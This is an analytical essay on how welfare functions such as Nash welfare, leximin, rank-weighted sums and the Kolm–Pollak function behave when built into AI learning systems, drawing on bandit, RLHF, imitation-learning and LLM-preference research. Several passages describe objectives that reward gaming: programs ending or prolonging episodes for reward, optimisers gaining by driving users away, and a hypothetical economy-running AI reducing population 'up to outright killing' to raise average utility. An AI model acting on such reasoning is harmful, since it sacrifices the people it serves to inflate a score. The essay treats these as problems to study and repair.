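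These calculations give no weight to future generations, so they don't rely on a tiny chance of saving a vast number of future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that governments should use this kind of calculation. Standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An argument based on the number of future people would support reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think a democratic government couldn't adopt that as policy.

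Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the benefits of AI may arrive slowly because tasks that still need humans hold back the rest of the economy. The dangers may not be delayed, since someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system. If these bottlenecks cut growth in the first model from 10% to 5% while the yearly risk stayed at 1%, even a planner with log utility would choose not to use the AI.

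## What learning systems do when the objective reaches zero

A learning program has to find out what each option would give everyone by trying options, usually in many small steps, whereas a planner who already knows this only has to compare scores. The shape of the objective near zero therefore affects whether the program can improve and what happens to the people it tests options on.

### Steep slopes and flat ones

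Many programs learn by calculating how a slight change to each of their settings would affect the objective, then adjusting the settings to raise it. When the objective is the sum of log utilities, its slope with respect to each person's utility u is 1/u, so a tiny gain for someone at 0.001 raises it about a thousand times as much as the same gain for someone at 1. This priority for the badly off is intended, but it can make training unstable.

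Suppose a program divides one unit between two people to maximize the sum of the logarithms of their shares, and the first person starts with 0.001. At each step, the program changes that person's share by 0.001 times the slope of the sum. The slope is about 999, so the first person's share jumps to about 0.999999, which leaves the second person with about a millionth. The slope is now about −999,000, so the next step would give the first person a share of about −998, whose logarithm is undefined. Capping the size of each step prevents this, but the cap then determines how much influence the worst-off person can have on the step.

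The logarithm has no slope at zero, but the raw product does. Its slope for each person is the product of everyone else's utilities. At (0, 2, 5) the slopes are 10, 0 and 0, so the program should help the first person. At (0, 0, 5) two people have nothing, but all three slopes are zero because helping any one person alone leaves the product at zero. The program therefore has no direction to follow.

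Programs that learn by comparing the rewards of sampled attempts can get stuck in a similar way, because if every attempt leaves somebody at zero, they all get the same reward. All this follows from the formulas, but we can't infer from them how often real training reaches such points. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) warn in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the geometric mean can be numerically unstable, and they add a small constant to each utility before taking logarithms.

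### One patient at a time

The multi-armed bandit is the standard model of learning by trial and error. For example, a hospital has k drugs and T patients who arrive one after another. Each drug has an average benefit between 0 and 1 that nobody knows in advance, and a program picks one drug for each patient. Researchers usually judge the program by its average regret, the gap between the best drug's average benefit and the average benefit of the drugs it picked. A program can have low average regret and still treat its first patients badly.

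Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, replace the average with a geometric mean over patients:

Nash regret = μ* − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

Here μ* is the best drug's average benefit, and m_t is the benefit that patient t can expect before the trial starts.

The usual bandit program, UCB, scores each drug by its average result so far plus a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of patients and n is the number of times it has tried the drug, and picks the drug with the highest score. Barman and colleagues prove that UCB can fail almost completely when judged by the geometric mean of patients' expected benefits. Suppose one drug always gives a benefit of 1 and the other almost never works. With 1,000 patients, UCB gives the second drug to about a dozen, so the average benefit is about 0.99. But the second drug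 fails so reliably that the same dozen patients get it in nearly every run. Their expected benefits are so close to zero that the geometric mean across all 1,000 patients falls below 1/1,000.

The example works only if the drug's average benefit is so small that it has more than 700 zeros after the decimal point. If the dozen patients could expect 0.01 instead, the geometric mean would still be about 0.95. Among a thousand people, a few values that are merely close to zero lower the geometric mean only slightly.

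Barman and colleagues fix the problem with two changes. Their program starts by picking drugs at random, so every early patient has a 1-in-k chance of getting the best one. It then uses a bonus of 4√(a log T / n), where a is the drug's average result so far. A drug that keeps failing therefore loses its bonus. With these changes, Nash regret shrinks roughly in proportion to √(k/T), so halving it takes about four times as many patients. This is about as fast as even average regret can shrink.

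The random start is essential. If the program gave out the drugs in a fixed rotation and one drug had an average benefit of zero, some patient would be certain to get that drug, so that patient's m_t and the whole product would be zero.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Random choice keeps the formula above zero, but it doesn't keep every patient's outcome above zero. If one drug is worth 1 and the other 0, each early patient has an expected outcome of 0.5, yet about half of them will get the useless drug.

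Fan and colleagues give an example with two users in which the better policy depends on whether we average over outcomes before or after taking the geometric mean. One policy tosses a coin and produces utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1). The other gives both users slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49. Under the coin policy, each user's expected utility is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expected utilities is 0.5, which is higher than the second policy's 0.49. But each outcome of the coin toss leaves one user at zero, so its geometric mean is 0. If we take the geometric mean of each outcome first and then average, the coin policy scores 0 and the second policy scores 0.49.

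Welfare economists call the first approach ex ante, because it evaluates people's prospects before the uncertainty is resolved, and the second ex post, because it evaluates the outcomes. Fan and colleagues prefer the ex post approach because, under the ex ante one, a policy can count as fair even if it is unfair in every episode. The main argument for the ex ante approach is that both users would choose the coin, since 0.5 is more than 0.49. The ex post rule goes against their shared preference, just as the planner with a ceiling on total value chose a prospect that was worse for both Ann and Ben.

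The ex post ranking of the two policies can change with the length of an episode. Suppose the same two users go through 100 tosses, and the program adds up each user's utility before taking the geometric mean. Their totals will typically be something like 54 and 46. The expected geometric mean is about 49.75, compared with 49 for the second policy, so even the ex post rule now favours the coin. Whoever sets the objective must therefore choose the period over which to add up a person's utility, and a shorter period produces more zeros.

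The ex post objective is also harder to optimise. Fan and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the best ex post policy, whereas an efficient method can find the best ex ante policy in small problems.

An ex post program also needs a record of what each user has already received. Suppose one of ten users, picked at random, receives 1 unit, and the program then chooses nine of the ten to receive 1 unit each. If it leaves out the user who already has a unit, everyone ends up with 1. A program without a record leaves out that user only one time in ten, and otherwise somebody ends up with zero. Its expected geometric mean is 0.1, compared with 1 for a program that uses the record.

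Fan and colleagues also tested programs on a simulated taxi service in which each route counted as one user. A program trained on a weighted sum completed the most trips in total but had the lowest Nash welfare, because it kept serving the nearest routes and neglected the others. This happened even though the researchers had searched for the weights that gave the highest Nash welfare. Their own program, which keeps track of what each user has received, had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total.

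### Zero along a single run

*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) moves the hospital problem towards the ex post approach. Its new measure takes the geometric mean within each run, using the average benefit of the drug each patient got, and then averages over runs. Regret on this measure is never lower than on the original one. Ghosh argues that the new measure suits clinical trials better because a trial happens only once.

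On this measure, no program can guarantee success if some drug might have an average benefit of exactly zero. Using such a drug even once reduces the whole run's geometric mean to zero, but a program that never tries a drug can't learn whether it is the best.

For example, suppose drug 1 always gives a benefit of 0.5 in two hospitals, while drug 2 gives 0 in the first hospital and 1 in the second. The hospitals look identical until the program tries drug 2, so the probability q that it ever tries it is the same in both. Its regret is at least 0.5q in the first hospital and at least 0.5(1 − q) in the second, so in at least one of them the regret is 0.25 or more, however many patients there are.

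Ghosh therefore assumes that every drug's average benefit is above some positive floor, f. The program doesn't need f as an input, and regret again shrinks roughly in proportion to √(k/T). The floor affects only a smaller term, proportional to log(1/f)/T. Lowering f from 0.1 to one in a million multiplies this term by six, but the term grows without limit as f approaches zero.

This guarantee is mainly useful in the very long run. With the constants in the proof, the bound for two drugs stays above 1, the largest possible regret, until there have been more than 80 million patients.

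In Ghosh's simulations of up to 10,000 rounds, regret fell as the theory predicts, and the quality of the worst option made little difference. But the worst option's average reward was never below 0.1, so the simulations don't test what happens near zero. They also can't have tested the full program with the proof's constants. Those constants would keep it in its first, exploratory phase until a single option had produced a total reward of about 34,800, which is impossible in 10,000 rounds.

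Barman and colleagues had already considered and rejected Ghosh's measure because it doesn't assess each patient's prospects separately. They also rejected a stricter measure based on patients' actual results. If the best drug cures 90% of patients, a single failure would reduce the geometric mean to zero, even if everybody got that drug. Ghosh's measure falls between the one they chose and the stricter one, because it depends on which drug each patient got but not on whether the drug worked.

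### Several people in every round

Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024), in *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, study a program that repeatedly chooses among K options, each of which affects N people. In every round the program sets a probability for each option, and its score is the geometric mean of the N people's expected utilities.

Earlier researchers had used the raw product as the score, and their programs' total regret over T rounds grew roughly as √T. Zhang and colleagues prove that with the geometric mean and N people, total regret grows as T^((N−1)/N), and that no program can improve on this rate. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with the product, but about 32 times as many with the geometric mean and five people, and 1,024 times as many with ten.

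The product of people's welfare and the geometric mean respond differently near zero because the geometric mean is the Nth root of the product, where N is the number of people. Suppose nine people have a welfare of 1 and a tenth person's welfare rises from 0 to one millionth. The product also rises from 0 to one millionth, but the geometric mean rises from 0 to about 0.25.

The hard case in the proof relies on this. Suppose there are ten people, ten options and a million rounds. Nine people get 1 whichever option is chosen. The tenth gets an average of 0.00001 from one option and nothing from the others. Trying the good option 100,000 times would produce only about one success, so the program can't reliably find it. If it spreads its choices evenly, the geometric mean is 0.25, compared with a best possible value of 0.32.

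When average utilities stay the same from round to round, the geometric mean has the same best strategy as the product, so it doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions. It only magnifies differences that are too small to detect. Whether the slower learning is a real loss depends on how much the tenth person benefits from having a hundred-thousandth of a unit instead of a millionth.

If utilities can change arbitrarily between rounds, a program may never learn to do well, even with two people. Suppose one person always gets 1, and each of two options gives the other person either 1 or 0. The program sees only the result of the option it picks, so it can learn how often each option gives the second person 1, but not how often both would in the same round. Zhang and colleagues construct two cases in which the options give 1 in 40% and 50% of rounds, but which differ in how often both would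 do so together. No program can tell the cases apart, yet the best strategy picks the first option 20% of the time in one and 31% in the other. If the program could see what every option would have given everyone, total regret would again grow roughly as √T, however many people there were.

Power means with a negative p penalise low utilities even more than the geometric mean does, and at first learning seemed much slower under them. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) returns to one patient per round and gives a program whose regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4) for p between −1 and 0, and T^(−1/(4|p|)) for p below −1. At p = −2, halving this bound on regret would take about 256 times as many patients. The guarantee also assumes that every drug has at least a minimum average benefit. With two drugs and a million patients, that minimum would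 be above 1, the highest benefit possible, so this result also applies only in the very long run.

*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) shows that the slow rates are avoidable. It considers options described by d features, which includes the ordinary bandit as a special case. Its algorithm's regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T for any fixed p. A negative p increases the regret only by a constant factor, about 20 for ten features and p = −2.

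Their program doesn't need a positive floor either. During exploration, it makes about half its choices by a lottery whose expected reward is at least 1/(d + 1) of the best available. This keeps everyone's expected reward above zero, but, as with the coin toss, someone may still get an option worth nothing.

### A language model with two welfare scores

None of these proofs covers the training of large language models, so the evidence for that case comes from experiments. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with the reward √(UL), where U is a score for the user and L is a score for the model. They chose this formula partly because the reward is zero if either score is zero, so neither score can be ignored in training.

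L gives 40% of its weight to the quality of the answer, 20% to its length and 40% to whether the model reasons in the required way, so it does not measure wellbeing in any ordinary sense. U gives 50% to quality and the rest to length and speed.

Before answering, the model writes a table of payoffs for itself and the user under several responses, such as answering directly or asking a clarifying question. It then picks the response with the highest geometric mean of the two payoffs. During training, the model sometimes gave both sides the same payoff in every cell. The sum, the product and the minimum then rank the responses the same way, so the choice of welfare rule no longer affected which response the model picked. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for giving the two sides different payoffs.

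They compared the result with a model trained on the average of U and L. The model trained on √(UL) scored higher on √(UL) in all four sets of test questions (0.50 to 0.43 in mathematics). It also had the higher average of U and L in all four (0.51 to 0.46 in mathematics), even though that average was the other model's training objective. If the other model's training had fully succeeded, no model could have beaten it on that average, so the advantage can't come only from a fairer balance between the two scores. Using the product may have made training easier, or chance may explain part of the gap.

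Three people also rated answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The new model averaged 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good answers. This suggests the whole method helps, but the raters didn't see answers from the model trained on the average, so their ratings can't show that training on the product works better than training on the average.

It is also unclear whether the veto at zero made any difference. The reward is zero if either U or L is zero, but a zero for quality alone does not have this effect, because U and L are weighted sums. U reaches zero only if quality, length and speed all score zero. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a worthless answer that is short, fast and correctly formatted would get 0.5 for U and 0.6 for L, and a reward of about 0.55.

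### Training on several groups' preferences

Zhong and colleagues learn a separate reward function for each group because, in their example with the compromise option B, pooling everyone's comparisons would make all three options look equally good. To keep every group's value positive, they add a large enough constant to all the rewards. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

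With this constant, they prove that the loss of Nash welfare shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from each group, and they extend the approach to the sum and the minimum. The steep slope that slowed learning in Zhang and colleagues' problem doesn't arise, because no group can get close to zero. But the constant also shrinks the advantage of the compromise, B. Without it, B has a geometric mean of 0.5 and the other two options have 0. With a constant of 10, B has 10.5 and the others have about 10.49.

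Zhong and colleagues briefly describe a different approach, MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It infers several reward functions from people's comparisons, without data on which group each person belongs to, then trains the language model to raise the lowest of those rewards.

The minimum has no steep slope at zero, because its slope is 1 for the worst-off group and 0 for everyone else. Only one group's preferences therefore guide the training at any moment, and a group whose reward can't rise could block improvements for all the others, as the untreatable patient did under the worst-off rule. This is an inference from the formula, and experiments have not established it. Another concern is that people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences to systems of this kind, as Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) show in work cited by Zhong and colleagues.

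### One person's data

A veto at zero may also conflict with privacy. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) design aid programmes that meet a form of differential privacy, which here limits how much one person's data can affect what everyone else receives. Their objective is the sum of welfare scores between 0 and 1, so changing one person's score can change the total by at most 1. They find that the welfare lost to privacy becomes negligible as the population grows.

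The geometric mean has no comparable limit. If 10,000 people are at 1 and one of them drops to 0, the average falls by 0.0001, but the geometric mean falls from 1 to 0. A programme might reject a plan because of one person's record, and anyone who knew the formula could work out that the plan would have left somebody with nothing. Jacobsen and Kohli's results are about the sum, so this conflict, too, is only an inference.

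## What learning systems do when their choices change who is counted

The programs in the previous section served a fixed number of people, but many real services lose users who get poor results. If the objective is an average over current users, it can improve just because those people left. Similarly, on the average view, a world is better without a person whose life is good but below average.

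### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a service with two groups of users. Each group starts with 1,000 people and gains another 1,000 every round. A program sorts cases into two classes using one rule for everybody, and the share of each group that leaves equals the program's error rate for that group. At first, the rule works well for both groups. Then chance makes one group slightly smaller, the retrained program fits the larger group a little better, and more of the smaller group leaves. After 500 rounds, the smaller group provides almost none of the data and gets poor results.

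In a simpler example from the same work, half the users want a setting of −1 and half want 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want. The program minimises average loss by choosing 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. If the share wanting 1 rises to 90%, the best setting becomes 0.8. The majority's loss then falls to 0.04 and the minority's rises to 3.24, so the average falls from 1 to 0.36.

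In this example, a user with loss x stays with probability e^(−x), so about 96% of the majority and 4% of the minority stay for the next round. If the whole minority left, the average loss would drop to 0.04 even though the setting stayed the same. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal split is unstable here, so any small imbalance grows.

In each round the program fits only its current users, and the minority shrinks as a side effect. An optimiser judged on its average over many rounds would have an incentive to drive people away, but the simulation doesn't test this.

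Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. It minimises the highest average loss that a limited change in the mix of users could produce. In practice, losses below a cutoff count as zero, and the program minimises the average squared excess above it. This puts an upper limit on every group's average loss. The designer needs to know a minimum for the smallest group's share, but not who belongs to which group. In the simulation, accuracy stays at about 80%.

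The remedy can cause more people to leave overall. When 90% of users want 1 and the cutoff is 0.9, the program chooses a setting of about 0.04, which gives the majority a loss of 0.92 and the minority a loss of 1.08. About 34% of the minority now stay, up from 4%, but only 40% of the majority stay, down from 96%. This is an extreme case, because the two groups want opposite things.

The losses from this remedy were much smaller in a test of text autocomplete. Hashimoto and colleagues trained systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, collected ratings from 1,000 online workers, and used them to simulate which users would stay. The remedy raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, with only slight losses for the majority. The workers copied tweets in whichever dialect the researchers assigned them,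 and no real service gained or lost users. Hashimoto and colleagues also warn that an attacker could create bad data that seem to come from a poorly served minority.

Small differences in retention can produce large differences in group size. If 1,000 people join a group each round, it settles at 20,000 members when 95% stay from one round to the next, but at 10,000 when 90% stay.

Requiring equal treatment may not stop a group from shrinking. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) study services that make better decisions about a group when it makes up a larger share of users, and that keep more of the group's members when those decisions improve. They prove that, under these conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. A fairness rule might require a lender to approve the same proportion of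 each group. If people leave because the lender misjudges them, that rule doesn't address the cause, and one group may almost disappear. Equalising error rates across groups would help, but the lender has to know that people are leaving because of errors.

### Ending an episode early

A program can also change how many steps count towards its score. In reinforcement learning, it collects rewards until an episode ends, and by default everything after the end is worth zero. Suppose ten steps remain. If each is worth −1, continuing is worth −10 and ending now is worth 0, so the program learns to end early. If each is worth +1, continuing is worth 10, so it learns to prolong the episode.

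Adding 2 to every reward turns one case into the other. If all episodes had the same length, this would raise every total by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. The addition matters only when the program can affect episode length, just as a critical level affects the ranking only when the population can change.

A reward of −1 per step makes sense if the designer wants a task finished quickly. The sign becomes a problem when it results from an arbitrary choice of formula, as it can in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a program to copy an expert. A second network estimates D, the probability that an action came from the expert, and the program's reward rises with D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive, so each extra step adds to the program's total reward under the first formula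 and subtracts from it under the second.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) uses two tiny environments to detect this termination bias. The program can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step is worth +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when steps were worth +1 and did worse than random choice when they were worth −1. Another implementation had the opposite bias. A program could therefore look skilful on a task where long episodes are good just because it avoids ending them.

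In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) showed how misleading this can be by fixing D at 0.5, so that the reward contained no information about the expert. With the negative formula, programs still learned to complete simple tasks, because finishing was the only way to stop losing about 0.69 per step.

The positive formula can reward a program more for continuing than for finishing. Suppose the last expert-like step earns 1 and ends the episode. A program could instead keep alternating between a wrong step worth 0 and an expert-like step worth 1. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, this loop is worth about 50. Jena and colleagues show that in such cases the loop is worth more than finishing whenever a reward keeps at least 62% of its value for each step it is delayed.

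### What an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed one repair in 2018, in which the program learns a value for the end of the episode instead of assuming it is zero. The program treats the end as an absorbing state, one it can never leave, and learns a reward for each step spent there. If each of the ten remaining steps is worth −1 and it learns that each step in the absorbing state is also worth −1, the program gains nothing by ending early.

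This repair works less well when an episode can end in several ways, because it learns a single value for the absorbing state and so treats all endings alike. In one of Jena and colleagues' tests, a program had to cross a room, and the episode ended when it reached the goal or touched lava. The repaired program settled for poor strategies in tasks of this kind. Jena and colleagues instead use the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for expert-like steps and negative for others. In a version of the loop example where a wrong step earns −1, finishing earns 1 and looping earns about −0.5. This reward did better in their tests with several endings, but these were small grid worlds with three runs per result.

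Learning a value for the terminal state resembles choosing a neutral level for non-existence. In both cases, calculating a total requires a number for what is absent, and that number determines whether adding steps or lives is an improvement. But an expert's behaviour gives evidence about when an episode should end, while nobody can demonstrate what never existing is worth. Ending an episode is also closer to death than to never being born, and the reward measures success at a task, which may have nothing to do with wellbeing.

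### Agents that appear and disappear

*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) considers teams of agents that share one reward and can join or drop out during an episode. Suppose a robot can hold a door open, which destroys it but later earns the team 10, or stay back, which earns the team 1. If the learning system counts the robot's future reward as zero once it is gone, the robot learns to stay back. The usual solution keeps a removed agent in an absorbing state until the whole team finishes, so that the later reward still affects what that agent learns.

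The program then needs some way to tell an absent agent from a present one. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by training a network to calculate the mean of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a placeholder filling any empty positions. A placeholder of 0 works, though learning slows as the number of empty positions grows, while 0.4 fails because it could be a real entry. Even when the placeholder is 0, the network has to leave empty positions out of the mean. The mean of 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.6, but counting an absent third agent as 0 would lower it to 0.4.

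Cohen and colleagues therefore designed a system that processes only the agents present. It clearly outperformed standard systems in tasks where agents join or die.

Because the reward belongs to the team, changing the number of agents doesn't by itself change the reward. If the objective were the average of separate rewards, removing a low-earning agent could raise it, and if it were the sum, adding one could raise it. This follows from the formulas, and the experiments don't test it.

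### An AI that controls the population

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an advanced AI that runs the economy and can control how many people exist. They argue that an AI maximising total human utility would create the largest possible population, with lives barely worth living, while one maximising average utility would keep the population small through "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". Killing could raise the average because the average at each moment counts only the people alive at that moment.

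The repugnant conclusion doesn't imply that a vast population of barely good lives is the best use of limited resources. Suppose 100 units of consumption are shared equally, and a person who gets c units has utility ln c. Total utility is highest, at 36.8, with 37 people who get about 2.7 units each. With 99 people, everyone's life is barely worth living and the total is only about 1. Average utility is highest with one person. If the AI could keep expanding resources, a much larger population would still be better on the total view.

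Growiec and Prettner also give a general formula that multiplies utility by N^ν, where N is the number of people. It gives the total when ν is 1 and the average when ν is 0. In the example, ν = 1/2 leads to 14 people with about 7 units each, so the right population depends heavily on the choice of ν.

Their numerical results don't test any of this, because population growth is fixed in advance and affects only the effective discount rate. If the planner discounts the future by 3% a year and the population grows by 1% a year, maximising total utility is equivalent to maximising average utility discounted by 2% a year.

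In this model, Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at death and assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so being alive is never worse than being dead. Without the subsistence assumption, the model could rank extinction above a poor but continuing society, for the same reason that a program receiving negative rewards ends its episode. In one of their scenarios, the AI switches itself off because it expects negative utility in the future, which leaves people dependent on machines they can't maintain.

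### How language models rank numbers of lives

Developers usually don't give a language model an explicit formula for how much an extra life counts, but researchers have tried to infer one from its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only the answers A and B. They then estimated utilities that would explain the answers. For numbers of lives in different countries, they fitted curves of the form

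U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives, and a and b can differ between countries. Similar curves often fitted very well for other goods too.

On a logarithmic utility curve, saving 20 lives instead of 10 adds as much utility as saving 20 million instead of 10 million. Under the total view, the second gain is a million times as large. The curve has no value at zero, so it can't represent an outcome in which nobody is saved.

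Mazeika and colleagues calculate an exchange rate by finding the numbers of lives at which two curves have equal utility. For GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* reports that about 20 American lives had the same utility as one Nigerian life.

GPT-4o would not necessarily trade lives at these rates at every scale, because the rate changes with the number of lives unless both countries' curves have the same slope. Suppose one country's curve is ln N + 2.3 and another's is 1.2 ln N. One life in the first country then equals 6.8 in the second, but 1,000 lives equal only about 2,150, or 2.15 each.

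The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the main findings didn't replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. The objection is serious because a forced choice can make a slight but consistent lean look like a strong preference. Other critics found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker when they reworded the question. Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

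Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, this time with reasoning. They put the same choices in different contexts, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

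That last figure needs some care because it depends on where zero is set. Pairwise choices don't determine a zero point, so Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero and defined an exchange rate as the ratio of two utilities. Moving the zero would change these ratios, but not Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates. A ratio is also very sensitive to error when its denominator is close to zero, which may help explain why, averaged across the models, the rate for the least stable 5% of pairs varied by a factor of at least 38.

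A consistent ranking doesn't guarantee consistent monetary values either. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' answers to different types of question implied the same monetary value for each item, and found persistent disagreement across question types.

Stable preferences may also have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted about 94% of new choices by seven models. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if their work was judged best. Work done for a highly ranked outcome beat work done for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 77% of comparisons,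 so the test could detect better work. But Zhou and Ackerman tested only the quality of writing, and a model that had to allocate medicine would face a task much closer to the original choices.

The Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Utility Engineering* researchers work, has since applied the exchange-rate method to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study by Ren and colleagues that locates an absolute zero point on a model's own scale, so that outcomes can count as good or bad for the model and not only as better or worse. If AI systems had wellbeing and this zero were their neutral level, it would determine whether running another copy added to total welfare. But a zero inferred from a model's stated preferences is weak evidence for either assumption.

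## Which repairs from welfare economics carry over to AI systems

Welfare economists often assume that a planner has reliable utilities, a short list of options and a fixed population. An AI system may have none of these, so a repair that works on paper has to pass three further tests:

- The scale test: the ranking should not depend on zeros and units that the system's data cannot settle.
- The extremes test: when an optimiser searches every available option, it should not sacrifice somebody for small gains elsewhere, or sacrifice everyone else because of a tiny difference to one person.
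- The population test: the system should not be able to raise its score by driving badly off people out of the count, or by adding enough barely good lives to outweigh any harm to the rest.

No power mean passes the scale test completely, because every one depends on each person's zero, each person's unit, or both. A repair can still leave the designer with fewer choices to make, or make a wrong choice less harmful.

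### Leximin

Leximin works for any utilities, including zero and negative ones. It uses only the order of people's utilities, so shifting or stretching everyone's scale in the same way leaves its ranking unchanged, but shifting one person's scale can change it. This matters when a program learns each group's rewards from pairwise choices, because those choices determine the rewards only up to an arbitrary added constant. The group with the lowest constant can look worst off whatever happens to it.

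Small estimation errors can also reverse decisions with large effects. Suppose one option gives three people utilities of 2, 100 and 100, and another gives them 2.01, 3 and 3. Leximin favours the second. If the program underestimates the first person's utility under the second option by 0.02, it picks the first option, and the other two people get 100 each rather than 3.

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) prove a more reassuring result in *Balancing Act*. If every estimated score is between α and 1/α times the true score, choosing the option with the highest estimated power mean loses at most 1 − α² of the best achievable value, which is 19% when α is 0.9. This bound also holds for the minimum. The example is consistent with it because the error there lowers the minimum by only 0.01, and the minimum doesn't include the 97 units that each of the other two people gains.

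Verma and colleagues used the sum, the product and the minimum to choose between reward functions that a language model had written for an Indian maternal health programme. In their simulations, staff could call 210 of 2,100 people each week and might want to prioritise groups such as older and low-income people. When the rules used scores from simulations, all three did better for the two prioritised groups than letting the language model choose.

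Their scores also show how easily a zero can arise. They measure each score as a percentage change from the default policy, so that policy scores zero, but their welfare functions are defined only for positive scores. If the product were applied to these scores anyway, a policy that makes both groups 10% worse off would rank equal to one that makes both 10% better off, since each has a product of 0.01.

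Leximin fails the population test. If the worst-off person in (2, 100, 100) leaves, the lowest utility among those who remain rises from 2 to 100.

Some evidence suggests that people want decision-makers to put the worst-off first. In the experiments in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, participants chose what they would hope for from an ideal, just decision-maker. Their choices fitted maximising the minimum, even in tasks with several steps, and to a lesser extent maximising the total. Their choices shifted towards maximising the total when they were told that they were players themselves.

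### Rank-weighted sums

A rank-weighted sum, also called generalised Gini welfare, is less extreme. It sorts people from worst-off to best-off and calculates

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, the weights add up to 1, and no weight is larger than the one before. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on w₁ gives the minimum. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, (0, 0, −20) scores −10 and (100, 100, 0) scores 50.

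Zero has no special role in generalised Gini welfare. Shifting everyone's utility by the same amount, or changing the unit for everyone, doesn't affect the ranking. An error of 1 in one person's utility changes the score by at most w₁. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) lists generalised Gini welfare among the functions that researchers have used in reinforcement learning with several stakeholders.

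Limiting each person's weight also limits how well the rule protects them. In the earlier example of three users sharing two network links, the third user gets y and the others get 1 − y each. For y up to 1/2, the score is

w₁y + (1 − w₁)(1 − y)

If w₁ is above 1/2, this is highest at y = 1/2, when everyone gets the same. If w₁ is below 1/2, it is highest at y = 0, when the third user gets nothing. Lowering w₁ from 0.51 to 0.49 therefore cuts the third user's share from half of each link to nothing. Maximizing the product instead gives that user a third of each link.

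People unaffected by a choice can also change how the options rank. Suppose one option gives Ann 2 and Ben 8, and another gives Ann 3.2 and Ben 6. With the weights above, the first option is better if Cara is at 10 and the second if she is at 0, because her place in the order changes the weights on Ann and Ben. If the weights always add up to 1, removing the worst-off person from (2, 100, 100) raises the score from 51 to 100.

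### The Kolm–Pollak function

The Kolm–Pollak function, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, also accepts any utilities:

W = −(1/κ) ln((1/n) Σ exp(−κu_i))

The designer chooses κ, a positive number. The function approaches the mean as κ approaches zero, and the minimum as κ grows.

Adding 5 to everyone's utility raises W by exactly 5, so a common shift never changes the ranking, but a change of unit can. Multiplying every utility by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying κ by 10, so a value of κ is meaningful only for a specified unit. For utilities (0, 0, −20), W is about −18.9 at κ = 1 and −11.4 at κ = 0.1, while the mean is −6.7.

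When κ is 1, large losses dominate the score. Raising the two people at 0 to a million each would add less than five billionths to the score, far less than raising the third person from −20 to −19.99. If 9,999 people are at 0 and one is at −20, the score is about −10.8, so a single mistaken record could determine which option is chosen.

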